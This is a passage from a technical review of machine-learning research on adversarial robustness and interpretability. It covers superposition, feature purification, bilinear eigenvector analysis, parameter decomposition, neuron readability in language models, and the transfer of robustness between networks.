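The jump from 126 to 351 in the last stage is consistent with an attacker activating many features slightly, as in the example with 5,000. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference builds up from layer to layer, because the false activations in one layer are the inputs to the next. But the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, left the number in the last stage almost unchanged. They attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack. Alternatively, PGD may drive the activations further from those the autoencoder was trained on, so that the autoencoder needs more directions to describe them. Comparing PGD with other large, unusual changes to the activations would help distinguish between these explanations.

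The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048, which is puzzling because those are the widths of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a standard ResNet18 has 512 channels.

### Sometimes the count goes up

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They too used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activation is spread over the learned directions. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activation, the effective number of features is

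$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights.

The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. With two classes of digits or clothing, the effective number of features increased, at most doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. It also fell in narrow networks but rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers increased up to fourfold. This increase disappeared when the network was reduced to a quarter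 of its width.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, and by losing features if it doesn't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10. It also fits the survey of filters by Gavrikov and Keuper, who found that adversarially trained networks use filters in the deep layers that would otherwise be idle. But in some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, which neither theory explains.

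The number of effective features can increase without more overlap. A layer with 512 channels that goes from 100 effective features to 400 still has a dimension for each of them. $F$ also rises if the network uses the same features more evenly. The autoencoder's settings can change the count for the same network, so Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons.

There is fairly good evidence that adversarial training reduces overlap in toy networks that are short of dimensions, mainly by making them represent less. The evidence from real networks is weaker. In image classifiers, two autoencoder measurements give conflicting results, and neither measures overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly concludes that controlled examples link adversarial vulnerability to shared directions, but that nobody knows how common this mechanism is in deep networks.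 Researchers also disagree about how much superposition real networks contain.

### Overlap between features and mixtures inside a neuron

Interference and the dense mixture are mathematically similar but have different causes. In the purification theory, a neuron that detects pattern $i$ responds to an input with the amount of that pattern plus tiny multiples of all the others, which is the same kind of sum as the readout formula. In both cases the extra terms hardly matter on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up.

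| | Overlap between features | Dense mixture in a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | More features than dimensions | Gradient steps that add a little of every pattern |
| Size of each term in the examples | 0.05 | 0.000145 |
| Signs of the terms | Differ from feature to feature | Follow the label, so all neurons share them |
| What a small attack can do | Switch on a single feature | Shift many neurons slightly in the same direction |
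| How to remove it | Represent fewer features | Trim the weights and keep every feature |
| Cost in clean accuracy | Probably some | Almost none |

Many of the measurements fit both explanations. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that attacks involve many patterns at once in an ordinary network and few in a robust one, and Gorton and Lewis saw the same thing in their toy networks. Measuring the angles between neurons doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because a shared mixture also makes the neurons' weight vectors overlap slightly.

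Real networks lose clean accuracy when they become robust. Dropping features to reduce overlap would explain this loss, but purification does not. On the other hand, most neurons in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks kept the main direction of their weights, which fits purification better. A network that drops some features and keeps the rest could show both effects, so each theory may describe part of what happens.

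The two explanations predict the most clearly different results for a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. If overlap causes fragility, such a network should be robust after ordinary training, as the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues nearly was. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network has more neurons than there are patterns, but clean training still leaves it fragile. The vision transformer with a full-width final layer was also fragile, which is evidence against overlap in that layer as the main cause. Testing the rest of the network would require widening every layer until its features fit, and that would require first knowing how many features there are.

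## Can a weight vector be treated as a feature?

Allen-Zhu and Li treat a neuron's weight vector as a feature, and argue that adversarial training removes contamination left by clean training. This only makes sense if the weight vector represents something definite. The subtracting neuron gives some reason to doubt that it does, since its weights pointed 45 degrees away from the quantity it detected. To count as a feature, a weight vector should at least have a function that people can identify, and it should not depend on arbitrary choices about how to write the network down.

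### Reading an algorithm from the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They claimed that people can understand both its neurons and the weights between them, and they used the term "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them.

One of their circuits detects curves. A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Its input comes mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 by 5 grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. If the earlier detector responds to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the neuron is excited by a short piece of curve at every point that a longer curve would pass through. If the earlier detector responds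 to the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the orientation that the neuron detects.

Olah and colleagues then set the weights by hand to follow this description, and the result behaved much like the original curve detectors. They found similar order in higher layers. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both.

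This is good evidence that large weights can have functions we can understand. But Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights in the curve detectors whose role they do not understand. These hardly matter for explaining how the network finds curves, but a dense mixture would consist of exactly such weights. A hand-made copy shows that the understood weights are enough for ordinary images, but not that the others are harmless under attack.

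### Eigenvectors in place of neurons

The ReLU makes it hard to say what a whole layer does from its weights alone, because each neuron switches on and off separately. Bilinear layers avoid this. Each neuron has two weight vectors, $w_a$ and $v_a$, and multiplies the two weighted sums together:

$$g_a(x)=(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top\big(w_av_a^\top\big)x$$

The score for a class, such as the digit 3, is a sum of these products with output weights $u_a$. It therefore equals $x^\top Qx$, where $Q=\sum_a u_a w_av_a^\top$ is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the score, because the rest always cancels. A symmetric table has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so the score becomes

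$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

The eigendecomposition rewrites the layer exactly and needs no data. Suppose a neuron has the weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that it computes $x_1x_2$. The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The neuron's output is positive when its inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, and we can't see this from either weight vector alone.

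In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained bilinear networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. The leading eigenvectors for a digit resembled its strokes or the whole digit, while those for clothing picked out particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

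The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This is useful because Allen-Zhu and Li had no obvious way to match neurons between two such networks.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer. They trained a network to output "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture, and "false" otherwise. The weights gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the hidden picture. People had solved the puzzle before on an ordinary network, but they had needed the data and a hint.

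### An attack built without any data

If the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to, an attacker should be able to use them to choose what to add to an image. Pearce and colleagues constructed such attacks without running the network on any images. They call these attacks adversarial masks, and each mask is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

Adding the eigenvector for a 3 would be the obvious choice, but eigenvectors that belong to different digits overlap, so it might raise the scores of other digits too. The mask $m_i$ therefore has to satisfy

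$$e_i\cdot m_i=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_j\cdot m_i=0\ \text{ for } j\ne i$$

for a chosen set of leading eigenvectors. A standard matrix operation, the pseudoinverse, gives the smallest pattern that does this. With two eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the mask for the first is $(1,-0.75)$. As with the subtracting neuron, the best direction for affecting one thing alone is not the direction of that thing. The mask for a 3 accordingly looks nothing like a 3, although the eigenvector does.

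The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network more often output the digit the mask represented. The masks worked even though the network had trained on noisy images, which had made its eigenvectors cleaner and more digit-like.

Another mask used only pixels near the edge of the picture, each active in fewer than 1% of the images. It worked on a network trained without added noise. Such networks have large weights at the edge, which Pearce and colleagues suspect come from overfitting to a few unusual images. In the earlier paper, adding noise during training removed these weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, so the weights were not necessary for accuracy.

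Pearce and colleagues compare their masks to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The comparison fits the first mask better than the second. The first uses an eigenvector for the digit 3, which predicts the label on ordinary images. The second, the edge mask, relies on weights on pixels that are nearly always blank. Those weights can contribute very little to accuracy, so the edge mask is closer to what Engstrom and colleagues call a bug.

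The method needs meaningful output directions to start from, and in deep networks these usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which does depend on data. It also applies only to bilinear layers. These perform almost as well as the layers in current language models, but the robust image classifiers in the earlier experiments use ReLUs. An eigenvector can also combine several patterns. Because the response is a square, one eigenvector can detect a 1 that slants left with its positive part and a 1 that slants right with its negative part.

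### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks and does not assume that a neuron is the right unit. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$$

Each part reads how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of $U_c$ to its output. The weight vector of neuron $i$ is row $i$ of $W$, which is $\sum_c U_{c,i}V_c$, where $U_{c,i}$ is the $i$-th entry of $U_c$. So if the parts are the real units, a neuron's weight vector will usually mix several of the directions $V_c$ even in a perfectly orderly network, and such a mixture is not necessarily contamination.

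Any matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method has to find a split that reflects how the network works. It looks for one in which only a few parts matter for any given text. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part for that text, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). If the estimates are right, switching off the unneeded parts should leave the prediction unchanged.

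The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, because an adversary chooses how far to switch off each part. It looks for the worst case:

$$\max_{g_c\le m_c\le1}\;D\Big(f(x;W),\;f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top\big)\Big)$$

Here $m_c$ is the setting of part $c$, and $D$ measures how much the network's predictions change. The adversary uses projected gradient descent, as attacks on images do, but keeps the input $x$ fixed. It changes the weights only by turning down parts that the method classifies as unimportant. A network that passes this test may be just as easy to fool with a changed input as any other.

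Considering the worst case is necessary because the effects of different parts can cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Switching off both leaves the output unchanged, which makes them look unimportant, but an adversary who switches off only one will change the output by 5.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 parts, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered for each token (a word or word fragment). Many had recognisable functions, such as responding to the word "it" or to an open bracket. Allowing for up to four times as many parts did not increase the number used, which suggests that the parts reflect structure in the network rather than ever finer distinctions created by the method.

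The adversary makes a large difference. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Without the adversary, six parts seemed to explain this, and keeping only those six raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary chose how far to switch off the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, which gave a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of test.

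The decomposition is far from complete. With only the parts whose importance was above 0.1, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 11% of its training. The decomposition also failed when the adversary searched for longer. The table gives the difference $D$ between the predictions, which is 0 when they are the same.

| Steps of the adversary's search | Difference from the original model |
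|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Braun and colleagues do not want complete robustness here, because a strong enough adversary could exploit random interference in parts of the network that a given text does not use. Many negligible contributions would add up, as they do with a dense mixture or overlapping features, but this adversary would be changing weights.

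They also hand-edited one part of a weight matrix that responds to the beginnings of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction so that the model would continue with the letter "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples did better, and the researchers say that they picked an easy case. Still, changing the model's behavior this way is stronger evidence that the part has a definite job than a plausible label is.

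### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, researchers from the same company, Goodfire, argued that the neurons themselves are mostly good units. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in these models. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

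Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough guide. It depends on what counts as one job, which is partly a matter of taste. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He also reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of a modernised InceptionV1 are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Both models had the same size and training data, so he attributes the original's hard-to-interpret neurons to its architecture.

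Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made more exact measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. They found that:

- setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%;
- a judge model that had read a short description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage or whether the passage was random text;
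- replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron;
- text written from the description could make a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the better the description fitted. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a language model can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

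Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it does to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for a question whose answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question whose answer is John, the author of a Gospel. The questions have only the name in common, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. This explains how a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

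A neuron always adds a multiple of its outgoing weights, which are a fixed list of numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by what they respond to and what they add steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

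So it is reasonable to treat the outgoing weights as a feature direction. But the theory of feature purification concerns the incoming weights, and the "John" neuron's incoming weights have to make it respond to two quite different contexts. Evidence that a neuron has one clear effect therefore doesn't show that its incoming weight vector contains one clear pattern.

### More neurons, but a smaller share

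The sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model, but inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate expert groups), the share fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

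| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also found that some of the apparent order in mixture-of-experts models comes from the sorting of tokens. Neurons in an expert group look selective partly because the model sends them only certain tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The same check remains to be done for the model that Goodfire used. That model also has one group of neurons that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting this group, their rule keeps about 18%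 of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

These results are consistent with single neurons being readable, but they make it harder to use readable neurons to explain one prediction. In the largest Gemma 3, such an explanation would involve 286,000 neurons.

### When one neuron serves several concepts

The oldest objection to treating neurons as features is that some respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate it contain whiskers and shiny bonnets, so it responds to cats and cars separately rather than to some subtle property they share. This makes its weights hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, a single weight represents 25 different connections.

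They also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal spread in the next layer across neurons that mostly detect dogs. They took this as evidence of superposition, with the network storing the car signal where it would cause little interference. Cammarata, who helped discover this circuit, now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron combines those signals to recover the car. He thinks neurons with several meanings mostly start with one and extend from it to others. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

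If that is right, people can trace how the mixture in a neuron's weights formed. It is still a mixture, because the neuron's incoming weight vector is the sum of the weights that respond to "do it yourself" and the different weights that respond to "iy".

### Different weights, same function

A feature should not change when the network's behaviour stays the same, but a weight vector can. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, constant $b$ and an outgoing weight $a$, any positive number $c$ gives

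$$a\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)=\frac{a}{c}\,\max(0,\;c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)$$

A neuron with incoming weights $(1,-1)$ and an outgoing weight of 2 computes the same function as one with $(100,-100)$ and 0.02, provided the bias is also multiplied by 100. The length of a weight vector is therefore not meaningful by itself.

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they have the same adversarial examples. A property of the weights that changes under rescaling therefore can't determine robustness on its own. Two of the measures in the studies of robust filters change in this way. Total variation doubles when a neuron's incoming weights double. Gavrikov and Keuper's sparsity measure compares each filter with the largest weight in its layer, so multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a hundred could make nearly all the other neurons' filters count as unused.

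Rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't change the direction of its weight vector, so cosines are a safer measure than lengths. In practice, training also removes much of the freedom to rescale. Most training includes a penalty on large weights, and for a given function the penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal lengths. Comparing lengths between networks with the same architecture and penalty is therefore reasonable, though not exact.

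In other kinds of layer, the function a network computes does not fully determine the direction of its weight vectors. Neurons in many current language models have two incoming weight vectors, one of which acts as a gate, and the output is proportional to the weighted sum from the other. Reversing the signs of the ungated vector and the outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. In attention layers, a standard transformer compares two tokens using the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of two weight matrices. Replacing $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$, so the rows of $W_Q$ can point in almost any direction within the space they span.

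Different weight vectors can produce the same computation, so the usual answer is to describe something that stays the same across them. The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer are one example, because swapping a neuron's two weight vectors, or lengthening one and shortening the other by the same factor, does not change the symmetric part of $Q$. Braun and colleagues face the same ambiguity, since doubling $U_c$ and halving $V_c$ leaves each of their parts unchanged, so they rescale the vectors before comparing them.

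### A deep weight vector needs the layers before it

People can view first-layer weights as pictures because these weights multiply colour values. *Visualizing Weights*, from the same project as the curve detectors, points out that researchers rarely look at the weights of other layers.

Deeper weights multiply activations instead, so a deep weight vector defines an input feature only together with all the layers before it. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector of the previous layer, the feature is the function $w\cdot h(x)$, and its robustness depends on $h$ at least as much as on $w$. For example, the earlier neuron with small weights on 3,072 colour values is easy to disturb, because an attacker at the 8/255 limit can move its weighted sum by 1.9. If a neuron in the next layer takes only that neuron's activation as input, with a weight of 1, its weight vector has a single non-zero entry and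 is as pure as possible. The attacker can still move its weighted sum by 1.9 if the first neuron stays active throughout.

Researchers deal with the problem by working through the layers in order. Olah and colleagues identified the features on both sides before they interpreted the weights between them. Pearce and colleagues work backwards from the output of a bilinear network, but they do not expect this to work for large models because the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers.

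Transformers are more convenient because every layer adds its output to a shared list of activations. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A neuron's outgoing weights can therefore be compared with those of a neuron many layers away. Incoming weights are harder to compare, because a neuron's input still depends on everything that earlier layers have added.

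### Weights that natural data never use

A weight vector also determines how a neuron would respond to inputs that never occur. Suppose a third of the 3,072 colour values are the same in every natural image, and the network first subtracts each value's average across images, so these inputs are always zero. Each training step adds a multiple of the input to the neuron's weights, so the weights on these inputs stay at their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them.

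These weights have no effect on natural images, so nobody who studies the neuron's activations on those images will notice them. But an attacker can change the constant values too. If the weights have a size of 0.02, an attacker who stays within the 8/255 limit can move the neuron's sum by 0.64 through them alone. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features relies on the same kind of hidden response.

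The edge mask shows that this happens in a trained network and that the weights involved need not be random leftovers. In language models, it is less clear which weights belong to working circuits and which are just noise that the model tolerates. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, breaks a one-layer model's prediction of "ACETYLCHOLINE" into the contributions of separate paths through the weights.

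One possible reply is to define the feature as only the part of the weight vector that affects activations on natural data. This definition works well for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't help with adversarial examples because it leaves out a part of the vector that an attacker can exploit. The weights therefore contain information that activations on natural data cannot provide, which is a reason to study them even if they are not features.

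### Readable neurons can still be fragile

If the 2026 studies are right, ordinary training already produces mostly readable neurons. Yet image classifiers trained this way have almost no robust accuracy, and in Elimadi's study the normally trained copy of GPT-2 did much worse under attack than the robust copy. So being feature-like does not seem to make weights robust. This is an inference, because the measures of readability do not include accuracy under attack. The strongest of those measures also come from language models, while most of the evidence on robustness comes from image classifiers.

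The bilinear networks provide a small direct test. When the networks were trained with noise, their leading eigenvectors looked like digits, but Pearce and colleagues could still use those eigenvectors to make the networks misclassify inputs.

Allen-Zhu and Li's model suggests why a neuron can be readable without being robust. In the running example, each neuron detects a single pattern, and the mixture in its weights hardly affects its response to natural inputs. Describing the neuron as a detector of that pattern would therefore predict its activations on those inputs almost perfectly. The neuron would pass every test of readability on natural data, but a small attack along the mixtures would still change the network's answer.

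Tests of readability concentrate on strong activations because the model depends on them most. Attacks of this kind, however, work through many weak contributions. Tigges and colleagues could delete 92.2% of the activations with little loss on ordinary text, but an attacker might still be able to use those activations.

The choice of test inputs therefore matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a critic of the Goodfire studies, asks which texts the results rest on and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and the odd tokens that make models misbehave. For robustness, the most informative comparison would use two copies of one network, one adversarially trained. Researchers could describe each neuron from natural inputs and then check the descriptions on adversarial ones. If adversarial training removes dense mixtures, the descriptions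 should stay much more accurate in the adversarially trained copy, even if both copies seem equally interpretable on natural data.

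## Can robustness be moved from one network to another through its weights?

If adversarial training stores robustness in a network's weights, copying the right weights into another network should make it robust without adversarial training of its own. The copy might include whole layers, or only the difference between a robust network's weights and an ordinary network's weights.

### Reusing the robust layers

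The usual way to reuse a network is transfer learning, which in its simplest form freezes every layer but the last and trains a new last layer for the new task. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, did this with adversarially trained networks, using only clean images to train the new layer. They then attacked the result with 20 steps of PGD. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 8/255 for networks first trained on CIFAR and 5/255 for those first trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a network trained adversarially directly on the new task.

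| Source of the frozen layers | New task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean training | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet, clean training | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% | 53.11% |
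| ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 29.54% |

Layers from robust networks clearly transfer some robustness, since layers from ordinary networks give practically none. The CIFAR-10 figures are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has 10% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 such a classifier has only 1%, so 15.21% is a better result.

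Robustness also transfers better between similar tasks. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network adversarially on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then gave it a new last layer. Its robust accuracy was 25.16% on those classes and 15.86% on the other half. When the new task had only a few images per class, reusing robust layers gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on that task. With more images, adversarial training gave more robustness.

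To find out which layers matter, they divided a robust network into 17 blocks, gave the last few new random weights and retrained those on clean images. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the blocks near the end, but its robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The drop agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which a network with robust early layers had 0% robust accuracy after its later layers were trained on clean images.

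New layers reduce robustness less when they come after all the robust ones. Shafahi and colleagues added up to five hidden layers on top of a robust ImageNet network, and its robustness did not fall. Adding five layers to an ordinary ImageNet network did not make it robust. Its measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD attack rose from 0.00% to 6.61%, but only because the loss had become so flat that PGD had almost no gradient to follow. An attack with a different objective brought accuracy back to 0.00%. The network with robust layers withstood that attack as well.

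### What a new last layer can undo

A short calculation shows why frozen layers protect a new classifier. Let $z(x)$ be the activations of the last frozen layer and $w$ the new weights for one class. An attack changes the score for that class by at most

$$|w\cdot z(x+\delta)-w\cdot z(x)|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2$$

If the attacker can barely move $z$, any new classifier with moderate weights is robust, whatever its classes are. But clean training may put large weights on combinations of activations that hardly vary between natural images, as it did with the less variable measurement in the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues.

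*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports roughly that the robustness of a robust network's last activations depends on which combinations of them the classifier selects, and that a simple change raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness by even more.

Results on clean accuracy conflict. In the table, robust layers always give lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks, and on finding and outlining objects in images. The source networks in the two studies may have differed in how robust they were. A network can also do well on a new task without staying robust on it.

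### A theory of inherited robustness

Yue Xing and colleagues explain the inheritance in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, using a version of Allen-Zhu and Li's model of sparse patterns and neurons with thresholds. Let $\theta_j$ be the total weight that the network gives to pattern $j$, added up over all its neurons. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by about $\varepsilon R$, where $R$ depends on which patterns the attacker can use:

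$$\|\theta_{\text{present}}\|_2\;\le\;R\;\le\;\|\theta\|_2$$

The lower limit counts only the patterns present in the input, and the upper limit counts all patterns. $R$ equals the lower limit only if every neuron contains at most one pattern. If a neuron contains two and one is present, that pattern switches the neuron on, and the attacker can then use the other even though it is absent from the input.

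For example, suppose there are 1,000 patterns, each with a total weight of 1, and an input contains ten of them. With pure neurons, $R$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the neurons combine the patterns in fixed groups of four and the ten patterns fall in different groups, the attacker can use 40 patterns and $R$ is about 6.3. If every neuron is active, $R$ is about 31.6.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied how networks change during training. Xing and colleagues instead compare the networks that training might produce, and prove that many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, including ones whose neurons mix several patterns. But in networks that come close to the lowest possible loss under attack, all but a vanishing share of the neurons contain only one pattern.

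A new last layer changes the weights $\theta_j$ but not which patterns share a neuron. If the neurons are pure, the attacker is still limited to the patterns that are present, even if the new task has different labels. The theorem needs every neuron to be pure, which is slightly more than the result about adversarial training provides. The new task must also be made of the same patterns as the old one. For clean pre-training, the theorem shows only that some of the best networks for clean data are fragile on the new task, not that training would find one of them.

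The theory extends to contrastive learning, where the network multiplies its outputs for two pictures to decide whether both show the same thing. Suppose an attacker slightly activates a pattern that is absent from one picture. If the other picture shows the same thing, the pattern is absent there too, so the product stays near zero, but if the other picture shows something different and contains the pattern, the attack changes the score. Adversarial training therefore purifies the neurons mainly through pairs that do not match.

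Xing and colleagues tested the inheritance of robustness with a ResNet-18 and PGD attacks at 8/255. For these results, they trained both the frozen layers and the new last layer on CIFAR-10.

| Training of the frozen layers | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
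| Adversarial, with labels | adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

The original adversarially trained network had 49.5% robust accuracy, so replacing its last layer with one trained on clean data lowered robust accuracy by 6.6 points. Layers from contrastive training did nearly as well, which means a network can learn robust features without labels.

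The 10.9% in the second row is far below the 76.15% that Loo and colleagues got from the kernel features of a clean-trained network. The second-row classifier uses only the activations of the last frozen layer, and after clean training, those activations alone do not seem to be enough for a robust classifier.

None of these accuracies shows that the neurons are pure, because any frozen layers whose output an attacker can barely change would pass the test, whether adversarial training cleaned their neurons or replaced them. Xing and colleagues also show pictures of first-layer filters, which each have fewer colours after adversarial training. That fits purification, but it also fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that robust first-layer filters are less diverse.

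### Adding robustness to a finished network

Copying every layer but the last moves nearly the whole network, so copying only the part of the weights that makes the network robust would be more revealing. In *Robust Weight Signatures*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023) tried to isolate that part by subtraction, but they studied robustness to 19 kinds of ordinary image corruption, such as blur, fog, noise and JPEG compression. They explicitly excluded adversarial attacks and used no adversarially trained networks.

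They start from one pre-trained network with weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$. Training it on clean images gives $\theta_{\text{std}}$, and training it on images with corruption $c$ gives $\theta_c$. The two changes are

$$v_{\text{base}}=\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta_{\text{init}},\qquad v_c=\theta_c-\theta_{\text{init}}$$

Both contain whatever the network needs to learn the classes. To remove that shared part, Cai and colleagues subtract the projection of $v_c$ onto $v_{\text{base}}$, and call the remainder a robust weight signature:

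$$\mathrm{RWS}_c=v_c-\frac{v_c\cdot v_{\text{base}}}{\|v_{\text{base}}\|_2^2}\,v_{\text{base}}$$

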